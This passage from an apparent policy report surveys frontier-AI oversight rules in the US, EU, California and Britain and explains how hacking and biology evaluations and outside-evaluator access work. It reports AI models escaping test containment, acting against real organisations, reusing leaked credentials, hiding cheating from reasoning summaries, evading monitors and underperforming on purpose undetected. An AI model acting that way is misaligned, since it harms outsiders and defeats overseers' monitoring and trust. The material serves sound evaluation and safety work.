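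Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Users also send Fable 5 questions over the internet rather than receiving a copy, and Commerce said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least its sponsors think it lacks that power now. The second ground is tied to particular countries, so it does not easily justify a ban that also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown grants, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis.

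The government began easing the controls before any court had ruled on them. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained blocked, so Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first, for organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

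Neither model now needs an export licence under that letter, but Commerce has kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. In its own announcement, it also offered access before release. The exact terms are not public, and Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and promised neither a hearing nor an appeal. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down as beyond the department's powers. The withdrawal may have left the court little to decide, in which case the question of the department's powers will stay open until Commerce sends another such letter.

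### How voluntary is the American system?

Refusing a review under Executive Order 14409 carries no penalty, but a company deciding whether to refuse knows that the Commerce Department can shut off a product within hours, on contested legal grounds, and that the dispute may be over before a judge hears it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the action against Anthropic and had not needed to. Access before release has probably moved closest to an obligation for Anthropic, because it made its promises while its products were under threat.

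Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June and approved its deployment. The letter arrived three days after the release. The account comes from one unnamed source with an interest in the matter, but if it is right, a developer can pass the voluntary test and still lose its product within days of releasing it. New evidence, such as a new jailbreak, can justify a reversal. For a review to be useful, though, companies would still need to know what kind of finding reopens a decision and who makes that decision.

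The administration also directly pressured companies that had not signed up. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others already did.

The administration's next general measure was also voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. After the summer's incidents,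 it also commits companies to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways.

The accord is more demanding than the order because it includes outside audits and continues to apply after a model is released. But it creates no legal duties, and the government has no role in the audits. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

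### The Federation of American Scientists' critique

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, made the most specific proposal for repairing the order. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch it. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president, and consultation is a weak check on a technical error.

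A benchmark built on outdated practice targets might miss a model that is dangerous against real ones, while a benchmark that is too easy might flag models whose abilities are already widely available. The second error is plausible, since the government and Anthropic disagreed in June about whether Fable 5's abilities were unusual, and the public had no agreed measure to settle the question.

FAS proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the MITRE Corporation, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from AI developers. The centres would check the evaluation, and federal agencies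 would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme under which independent assessors examine cloud services before agencies approve them.

The second complaint is that nobody can tell what makes an organisation a trusted partner. FAS wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. A regional power company could then see whether it qualifies and, if officials turned it down, cite the criterion it thinks it meets.

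The proposal on partners looks easier to adopt. Publishing who may apply reveals nothing about the classified threshold, and it would make favouritism harder to hide. Outside assessment is also sensible, but the proposed laboratories, though independent of AI companies, depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be good at finding technical errors but less able to resist pressure from the NSA, whose work they would check. They would also add time to a review that is supposed to take no more than 30 days, though FAS considers the delay manageable. Neither proposal would change the export-control powers that did the most damage to Anthropic's business in June.

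### The US testing centre and its new name

NIST's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late November 2026. The change probably follows from another order Trump signed on 29 September, in which he told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

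The centre's job has changed little. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the government considers burdensome. It can neither compel a developer to hand over a model nor block a model's release.

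This leaves two American testing tracks with different scopes. The NSA controls the classified measure, which covers only hacking. CAISI's mandate is broader and mostly open, but its findings do not determine whether a model is covered. The tracks are less separate in practice, because the May 2026 agreements allow CAISI to work in classified environments, and CAISI tested GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that those safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

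It is unclear how much of this work the public will see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. If there was a pause, it was not total, since the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released that June. The centre also continues to produce guidance, which companies can ignore. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and has released practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

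### The European Union's binding rules

Unlike the NSA's threshold under the American order, the EU AI Act's threshold is public, so a company can work out for itself whether its model exceeds it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of knowing that it will. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a smaller model with specialised training may hack better than a larger one without it. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

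Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require a government test before release, and no European authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

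A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must still comply and show it by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

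Signatories also commit to using qualified, independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could exempt many models, because few organisations can test a frontier model for hacking. Under the code, developers should give evaluators enough access, time and computing power for serious work. By the time a model goes on the market, the developer should also have sent the Commission's AI Office a report describing its risks and safeguards.

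The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to demand access to the model, including its source code, through its programming interface or other technical means. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and under Article 93 it can restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

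On paper, this power is stronger than any in the American order. It is also more predictable than an export-control letter, because the Act names the grounds and the developer can contest the decision in court. But the Commission's power to restrict a model will mostly apply once the model is already in use, and recalling published weights achieves little. The Act also applies to models placed on the European market, and a developer that first gives a model only to American partners may not yet have placed it there. The stage at which the US government asks for access could therefore pass before the European duties apply.

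### California's SB 53

California has the most important US state law on frontier models, mainly because so many leading developers are based there. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

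These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An AI-assisted break-in that a criminal directs at every step might therefore fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition.

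Before or when releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to hire any. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of risks from its internal use of models, which partly fills the gap left by testing only at release. It must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

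California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can order a test or stop a release. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state mainly checks whether the developer follows it, so the law is weakest where a developer promises little.

### Britain's voluntary testing

Britain's AISI is one of the most experienced government evaluators, but it has almost no legal backing. It tests models before and after release under agreements with developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model, set conditions for its release or make a company fix problems found in testing. Members of Parliament have called for a law, but the business secretary rejected mandatory tests in early December 2026, so AISI's access still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

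So far that has been enough to get AISI early versions of important models, including Mythos Preview. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because AISI's testers are skilled and their findings help developers fix problems. But the arrangement is fragile, and a British law could only partly fix that. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but most frontier models come from American companies, and Parliament could not make the US government allow the tests. Read literally, the US licence requirement of 12 June also covered British government evaluators, as foreign persons, and nobody has confirmed that AISI counts as a trusted partner under the American framework.

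### The rules compared

| Rule or arrangement | Binding? | Who tests | When | Which risks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Federal agencies; the NSA director sets the threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Hacking | Only the developer |
| US export-control letter | Yes, for the company that receives it; legal basis contested | No test required | At any time, including after release | National security, including use by foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department, by requiring a licence |
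| CAISSI agreements (US) | No duty to join | CAISSI | Before and after release | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats | Only the developer |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | The company and an external auditor or evaluator | During training and use | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, unintended break-ins | Only the developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act yes, code no | The developer; outside evaluators under the code; the Commission if it chooses | Before release and throughout the model's life | Systemic risks, including weapons, loss of control, hacking and manipulation | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; no approval needed beforehand |
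| California SB 53 | Yes | The developer; outside evaluators optional | Risk summary due by the time of release; regular reports on internal use | Catastrophic risks as the law defines them | Only the developer; the state can seek penalties |
| British testing by AISI | No | AISI | Before and after release | Hacking, biology and safeguards, among others | Only the developer |

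## How is a test of offensive capability built and run?

Whatever rule or agreement applies, evaluators make most of the detailed decisions about a hacking test, and small decisions can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the steps in testing Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. One test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model receives a known software flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, called an exploit. University researchers designed ExploitGym with feedback from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

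### One test from start to finish

The evaluator first decides what they want to learn from the test and which result would change a decision. A model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability needs stronger safeguards even when only OpenAI's own staff use it. A model can meet the threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. It can also do so by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. ExploitGym cannot show whether a model meets either condition, because its tasks start from flaws that somebody has already found. OpenAI's experts therefore also tested Astra in a laboratory on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas.

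The evaluator then chooses which checkpoint, or snapshot saved during training, to test. The choice can affect the results: Claude Mythos Preview's results in AISI's tests improved markedly between two checkpoints. The evaluator also decides which safeguards to remove. The British and American institutes switched off the outer safeguards of US models when comparing these models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

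Each ExploitGym task includes the target program's source code, a compiled copy to attack, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model prepares its attack on one machine and runs it against another. A practice network takes more work to build, because its builders must invent a company, install its services and make sure that at least one route leads to the goal. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in some runs in July 2026, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and it is adding checks that the intended route works.

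The model also needs a harness, the software that connects it to hacking tools and keeps it on task. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 15th of 18 models, with a score of 13. When the firm added a harness built for attacks, the model rivalled Mythos, closing a gap of 67 points. In its browser and operating-system tests, OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which can work on parts of a problem in parallel.

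The evaluator also sets a budget. OpenAI capped the number of tokens in ExploitGym but not the time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Network access makes a test more realistic but less safe. The original ExploitGym let models reach a short list of sites for installing software. OpenAI used a revised version that keeps the machines offline throughout the run. This makes it harder for the model to cheat or escape, but limits it to the tools the evaluator thought to install. In its July tests, AISI left practice networks connected to the open internet so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

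The instructions then have to state what the model may attack. OpenAI (2026) notes that the prompt in AISI's July test listed the practice networks as in scope and several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the model could use the internet. In the three incidents at Anthropic, the prompts did not limit where the model could look for the flag. Scope instructions should also cover what the model could reach if the network rules failed, because that is when the instructions matter most.

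A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators run each task repeatedly. They have to reset the machines between attempts, because a model can benefit from an earlier intruder's work, as RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* observed. They also have to choose how to count successes. The security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of them but had an average success rate of 59%. The first figure matters more if an attacker can retry unnoticed, but the average matters more if one failure would give the attacker away.

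ExploitGym scores attempts automatically. The software generates a new flag during the test, so the model can't use a memorised one and has to run its own commands on the target to get the flag. A second AI system checks that the attack used the intended flaw, since a success that used another flaw can be misleading. In a similar test called ExploitBench, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, but remembered a different flaw from 2024 and used that to get in. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result. OpenAI then built a version from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. On that version, Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

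A score can also hide that a model cheated or gave up, so evaluators read the transcripts. ExploitGym, as quoted by Willison, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had judged a flaw impossible to exploit. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests after discovering that some interim versions of its model had worked out from a badly chosen variable name that exactly one of five answers was right.

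When Anthropic widened its search for escapes, it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the incidents Anthropic already knew about, which is some evidence that the method works. Claude may overlook the same things in other Claude models that it would overlook in itself, but without a model to review them, most of the transcripts would go unread.

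Finally, the evaluator reports the result, along with the model version, safeguards, budget and number of attempts. Astra solved 42.4% of the ExploitGym tasks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In the laboratory, it broke into a build of the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company told the products' maintainers about the flaws but did not name the products publicly, because some systems might still lack a fix.

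Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, while Irregular tested without access to the public internet. But a threshold that depends on the word "hardened" leaves the evaluator a lot of discretion.

### Layers of containment

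Evaluators use several containment barriers because any one can fail. AISI now recommends that containment not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits.

Running tests on separate machines protects the evaluator's own systems. AISI runs models in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the rest of its infrastructure. Anthropic uses dedicated equipment with no access to customer data. This separation does little to protect outsiders if the machine is connected to the internet. In July, models in AISI's tests took action against real people and organisations without breaking out of their virtual machines.

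Network rules protect those outsiders, and the safest rule allows no connections. An evaluator who permits a few services has to trust the software that provides them. OpenAI's models escaped that same month through an unknown flaw in a program for downloading software packages.

The test machine should hold only passwords and access keys that open nothing outside the exercise, to limit the damage if the model breaks out. But models can also find credentials elsewhere. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another developer's model had left in public view. The model being tested also needs protection from theft, so OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts who can use them.

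Logging can reveal a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it cannot stop an attack. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April 2026, and it discovered them in July because it still had the transcripts. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed them. The evaluator should store the log where the model can't edit it.

Live monitoring can alert staff to a problem while they can still act. On 28 July, three days after unauthorised activity began, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Such monitoring might have flagged or blocked the activity sooner, and AISI is now building it. OpenAI has a system that checks its models' actions and written reasoning and alerts staff who can stop the work. When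 OpenAI instructed Astra to evade this monitoring during sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded.

A stop procedure limits how long a failure lasts. It must specify in advance who may halt a test and what they should switch off. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. Stopping a test cannot take back a message the model has already sent or a file that strangers have already downloaded.

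### What does a success show?

Hacking tests differ in how much help the model gets and in what it has to achieve.

| Kind of task | Example | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | Cybench, 40 tasks | A practice system with a built-in weakness | Retrieving the hidden text |
| Reproducing a known flaw | CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | The source code of a real program, usually with information about the flaw | An input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one |
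| Exploiting a known flaw | ExploitGym, 898 tasks in the original version | The code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Running commands on the target and retrieving a flag |
| Attacking unmodified products | FrontierCyber, 226 tasks | Current software or hardware and a goal | Reaching the goal through any flaw |
| Multi-step range | "The Last Ones", 32 steps | Initial access to a simulated company network | Reaching a protected database |

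Cybench is mainly of historical interest. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes Cybench's tasks as professional-level challenges from recent competitions. They were the 40 challenges in Anthropic's first hacking tests. Solving one shows that the model can apply a particular skill to a puzzle designed to be solvable. Such tasks are cheap and easy to score, but many are now too easy for the best models. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag set because its models solve nearly everything in it.

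CyberGym tests models on flaws from real software. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the model sends trial inputs to a server, receives feedback on whether they crash the program, refines them and submits one for scoring. The tasks have four difficulty levels, which differ only in how much information the model gets. At level 0, it gets only the source code and has to find the flaw itself. At levels where it also gets a description of the flaw, success shows that it can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than discovering one.

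Running each input against the flawed and repaired versions of the program checks whether the model triggered the intended flaw, but the check depends on a good repair. If the repair is incomplete, a correct input can crash both versions and count as a failure. CyberGym's developers found 18 incomplete repairs, according to *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026). An input can also pass by triggering a different flaw, so the paper audits accepted answers as well as rejected ones.

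A crash alone does not give an attacker control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (2026) calls triggering a flaw and exploiting it "fundamentally different tasks", because exploitation requires a detailed understanding of how the program uses memory and how to bypass its protections. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained far behind another of its models, Mythos 5, at exploiting them.

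*ExploitGym* (2026) tests exploitation directly. Its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Evaluators can switch common defences on or off. In the original tests in May 2026, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Every other combination of model and harness solved fewer than 15. Astra's 42.4% comes from a revised version with 869 tasks, so the results are not strictly comparable, although the increase is too large for the 29 missing tasks to explain. A success shows that the model could attack organisations that have not yet installed a fix for a published flaw, but not that it could have found the flaw itself.

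ExploitGym gives no partial credit, while ExploitBench awards points for 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running any command the attacker likes. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, even though it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 on average. Partial credit reveals progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but a reader who sees only the 32% might think Kimi K3 can take over about a third of the targets.

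FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's tests, comes closer to real attacks because nobody plants a flaw or plans a route of attack. Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. In one success, Astra ran its own code in a browser engine, but the evaluators had disabled a browser protection that an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past.

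All these tests can miss failures that appear only when a model has to combine its skills. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often handle individual tasks well but fail to put them in order or to recover from their own mistakes. Astra averaged 59% on its ten scenarios, but succeeded every time on Irregular's short tasks in attacking networks.

### The 32-step corporate network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. According to The Decoder, the model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and records how many of the attack's 32 steps it completes.

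| Model | Results published | Complete runs out of 10 | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, not named | July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

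Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts in April must have averaged about 18 steps, given its overall average of 22. If the unnamed models with six and seven complete runs are also the ones that averaged 28.5 steps, their failed attempts reached about step 22, so the best models were finishing more often and getting further when they failed. Small differences in the table mean little, though. The Decoder gives GPT-5.5's earlier result as two complete runs, one fewer than AISI later reported, and a difference of one run in ten attempts could easily be chance.

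The results probably understate what the models could do with more computing. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with a higher one. The step count also does not show whether a model got stuck because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

A complete run shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, once someone has given it access and told it to. It doesn't show that the model could get in from outside, and the range, unlike a real network, contains a route deliberately built for an intruder. By July, four publicly released closed models (whose weights the developers keep private) had completed the range. With an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps completed, the range has little room left to distinguish the strongest models. AISI expected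 this in April and planned harder ranges with active monitoring and defence.

### Why do biological and chemical tests use substitutes?

A hacking test can include a real attack because the evaluator owns the practice machine and can delete it afterwards. Making a pathogen or nerve agent to test a model would create the danger that the test is supposed to help prevent, and could also be illegal and take months. Evaluators therefore test knowledge and skills that would help with such a weapon but are safe to examine separately.

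The simplest substitute is a set of questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's tests of Astra included 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts only if the model picks all the true ones and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the level the best fifth of the experts reached, and Astra scored 55.8%. On 156 questions about mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, it scored 48.4%, also above the experts' threshold of 36.4%. But on 108 questions about published procedures, it scored 41.4%, below the threshold of 54%. Whether a model outperforms experts therefore depends heavily on the questions and on which experts the evaluator recruited.

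Refusals make the scores harder to interpret. On another set of 60 questions, Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model crosses it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The higher figure is more cautious because someone may find a way round the refusals, although the model would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

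Harmless laboratory tasks test whether a model can predict how a biological system behaves. For one task, OpenAI used measurements of 411 small changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein that is not itself a biological threat. Astra was given about half of the measurements and had to predict the rest, which it could not have memorised because they were unpublished. It scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.60. Another task used viruses that infect only bacteria. Astra scored below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests of this kind, so it looks much stronger at troubleshooting familiar experiments than at making the predictions needed for new biological designs. OpenAI based the thresholds partly on surveys and expert judgment, and calls them preliminary.

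Neither approach shows whether a beginner could do the practical work with a model's help. To test that, evaluators can randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that uses the model and one that works without AI. Both groups then attempt the same harmless procedure, such as preparing a safe chemical compound or growing a harmless microbe. The difference in their success rates is the uplift. This is better evidence about misuse by beginners than an exam score, because the volunteers have to understand the advice and carry it out by hand. But a trial needs laboratory space, supervision and enough volunteers to detect a modest effect, and a developer may have released a stronger model before it ends.

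## How much access do outside evaluators need?

A developer's own staff can run these tests on any version of a model, while an outside evaluator can run only the ones that the developer's terms allow. How much access the evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator who can only reach a model over an ordinary internet connection can still show that it is able to take over a practice network, if it does so in a test. Showing that a model can't do something, or that its developer would notice if it misbehaved, takes far more access.

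### Structured access and black-box audits

The idea of controlled access came out of a debate about publishing. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers were treating a model only as information to share or withhold, although it is also a tool that people can use without having a copy. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. OpenAI was already giving approved users access to GPT-3 over the internet. Users who connect this way can't remove the safeguards, as they could with a downloaded copy, and the developer can cut off their access later. Shevlane suggested that academics could study a private model's inner workings on similar terms.

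In 2024, outside evaluators of the leading models mostly had little more than black-box access, which let them see only what goes into a model and what comes out. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) objected that nobody can try every input a model accepts. Evaluators therefore find the failures they think to look for, and can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues wanted evaluators to have white-box access to the weights and the model's internal activity, as well as "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results.

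*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system and works the same way on any model. Casper and colleagues partly agree, since they consider black-box access useful but not sufficient.

### Six levels of access

Evaluators with only the public interface see what an ordinary user would get, filters included. They can test whether a criminal with a normal account could get help with a break-in, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. Limits on the number of requests can also make their sample too small to be reliable, and public access comes too late to influence the release.

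A reduced-safeguard version lets the evaluator measure the ability that the filters hide. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one (METR, 2026). If the evaluator can switch individual filters on and off, it can also measure how much protection each one adds. But if the model gets stuck halfway through the practice network, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model lacks a skill, misunderstood the task or held back on purpose.

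The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which it produces before it answers or acts, helps to tell these apart. Users often see only a summary. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of its summaries while calling it cheating in its reasoning, according to Forkast. But the reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating, and in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

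Permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further, allows a more direct check on underperformance. An evaluator trains the model on examples of solved break-ins and then tests it again. If the score jumps, the earlier failure was a poor guide to what a thief could get out of the model. If the model still fails, it is more likely to lack the ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this access as especially valuable for models that users can modify themselves. The result can still be ambiguous, because training may teach a skill rather than uncover one, and a real attacker may have more data and computing power than the evaluator.

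Evaluators can have more or less access to a model's internal activity and weights. With the least access, an evaluator sees the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the decisive command, an evaluator might need thousands of runs to see it happen, but could calculate the chance directly from those probabilities. With full access, the evaluator can look for internal signals that accompany deliberate underperformance, or change the signals to see whether a dangerous behaviour appears. These methods have uncovered behaviours that ordinary tests missed in models with public weights, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. Evaluators also can't tell from a model's internals whether the company's staff are supervising it properly.

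Evaluators need internal records and people to question if they are to learn whether the company tested the version it released, whether its own results contradict theirs, and what went wrong during internal use. Companies can provide very little of this. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI only assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's. Anthropic provided much more in early 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for review (METR, 2026). After incidents, METR also wants investigators to interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But the company selects the records, and an outsider often can't tell what is missing.

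One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. An evaluator who has the entire training dataset but can only query the model will still find a backdoor very hard to detect.

### What do the standards ask for?

The European code of practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three packages based on their reading of the code. The basic one, for minor updates and low-risk models, includes a version of the model with reduced safeguards, several checkpoints, the model's written reasoning, and outline information about training and safeguards. For models with a large jump in capability, they would add fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. The deepest package, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result, adds full internal reports and access to the model's internal activity.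 They think developers could provide the middle package today. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

Governments and industry have been less specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators in July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Guidance can make evaluators' work easier to compare, but it can't force a developer to give them access to a model. The developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer.

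Access has been uneven in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses, which is more than the basic package requires. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more than an outline of its training data.

### Time, computing power and freedom to publish

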